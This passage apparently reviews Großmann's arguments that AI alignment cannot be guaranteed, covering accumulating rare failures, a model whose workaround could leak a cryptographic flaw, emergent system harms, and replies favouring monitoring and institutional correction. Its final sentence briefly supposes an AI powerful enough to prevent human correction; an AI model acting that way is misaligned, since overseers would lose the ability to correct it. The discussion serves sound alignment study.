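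The second argument is that developers cannot get a general guarantee even for a fixed target. Großmann accepts that they can solve narrow problems under restricted conditions, but warns that rare failures add up. If an AI makes a serious error once in a million uses, a billion uses a day will produce about a thousand such errors daily. One failure can also spread to other systems, and competition may favour AIs that cut corners.

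Useful abilities can create loopholes. In one of Großmann's examples, a model has to build a secure chat program but must not help anyone attack software. It notices an unknown flaw in a common cryptographic library and avoids the affected function. An observer who sees the odd workaround could infer where the flaw is. The model could prevent this by using the faulty function, but the chat program would be insecure.

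The third argument is that a system can behave badly even when each of its parts behaves well. A program that predicts crime may send more police to one district, where they record more crime, which leads the program to send still more police. This can happen even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. Similarly, if many AI agents each help one person submit a comment to a public consultation, the comments can overwhelm the officials who have to read them.

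Großmann considers several replies:

- People could agree on a fair procedure for choosing an AI's principles, instead of agreeing on values. Großmann finds this more plausible than a single set of values, but then people have to agree on what makes a procedure fair.
- Developers could prove safety, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose. Großmann shares the doubt that anyone can build an accurate enough world model.
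- Approximate alignment may be good enough. Großmann agrees that it is for many uses, but not where rare failures can accumulate or spread.
- People and institutions may limit the effects of AI, as they have with other technologies. Großmann agrees, but expects institutions to change in response to AI, which can create new risks.

The reply about approximate alignment is stronger than Großmann allows. The number of failures grows with the number of uses, but so do the benefits, and the important questions are how bad each failure is and whether people can recover from it. Waymo's fleet has many more crashes than a fleet of ten cars would, but it injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

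Großmann recommends that people keep monitoring AI's effects, hold those who deploy it responsible, and prepare institutions to respond quickly when something goes wrong. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with human societies, which rely on rules and correction because no institution is perfect. It warns that people who believed they had achieved perfect alignment would stop watching for problems.

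Another objection is that alignment is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every kind of harm. Großmann replies that this assumes people can identify catastrophic risks in advance, which is difficult in a complex society. That is a good reason to keep watching for new risks. But monitoring and repair work only if people survive the failures they are supposed to learn from, so even under Großmann's approach, people must get some things right before an AI is powerful enough to prevent correction.
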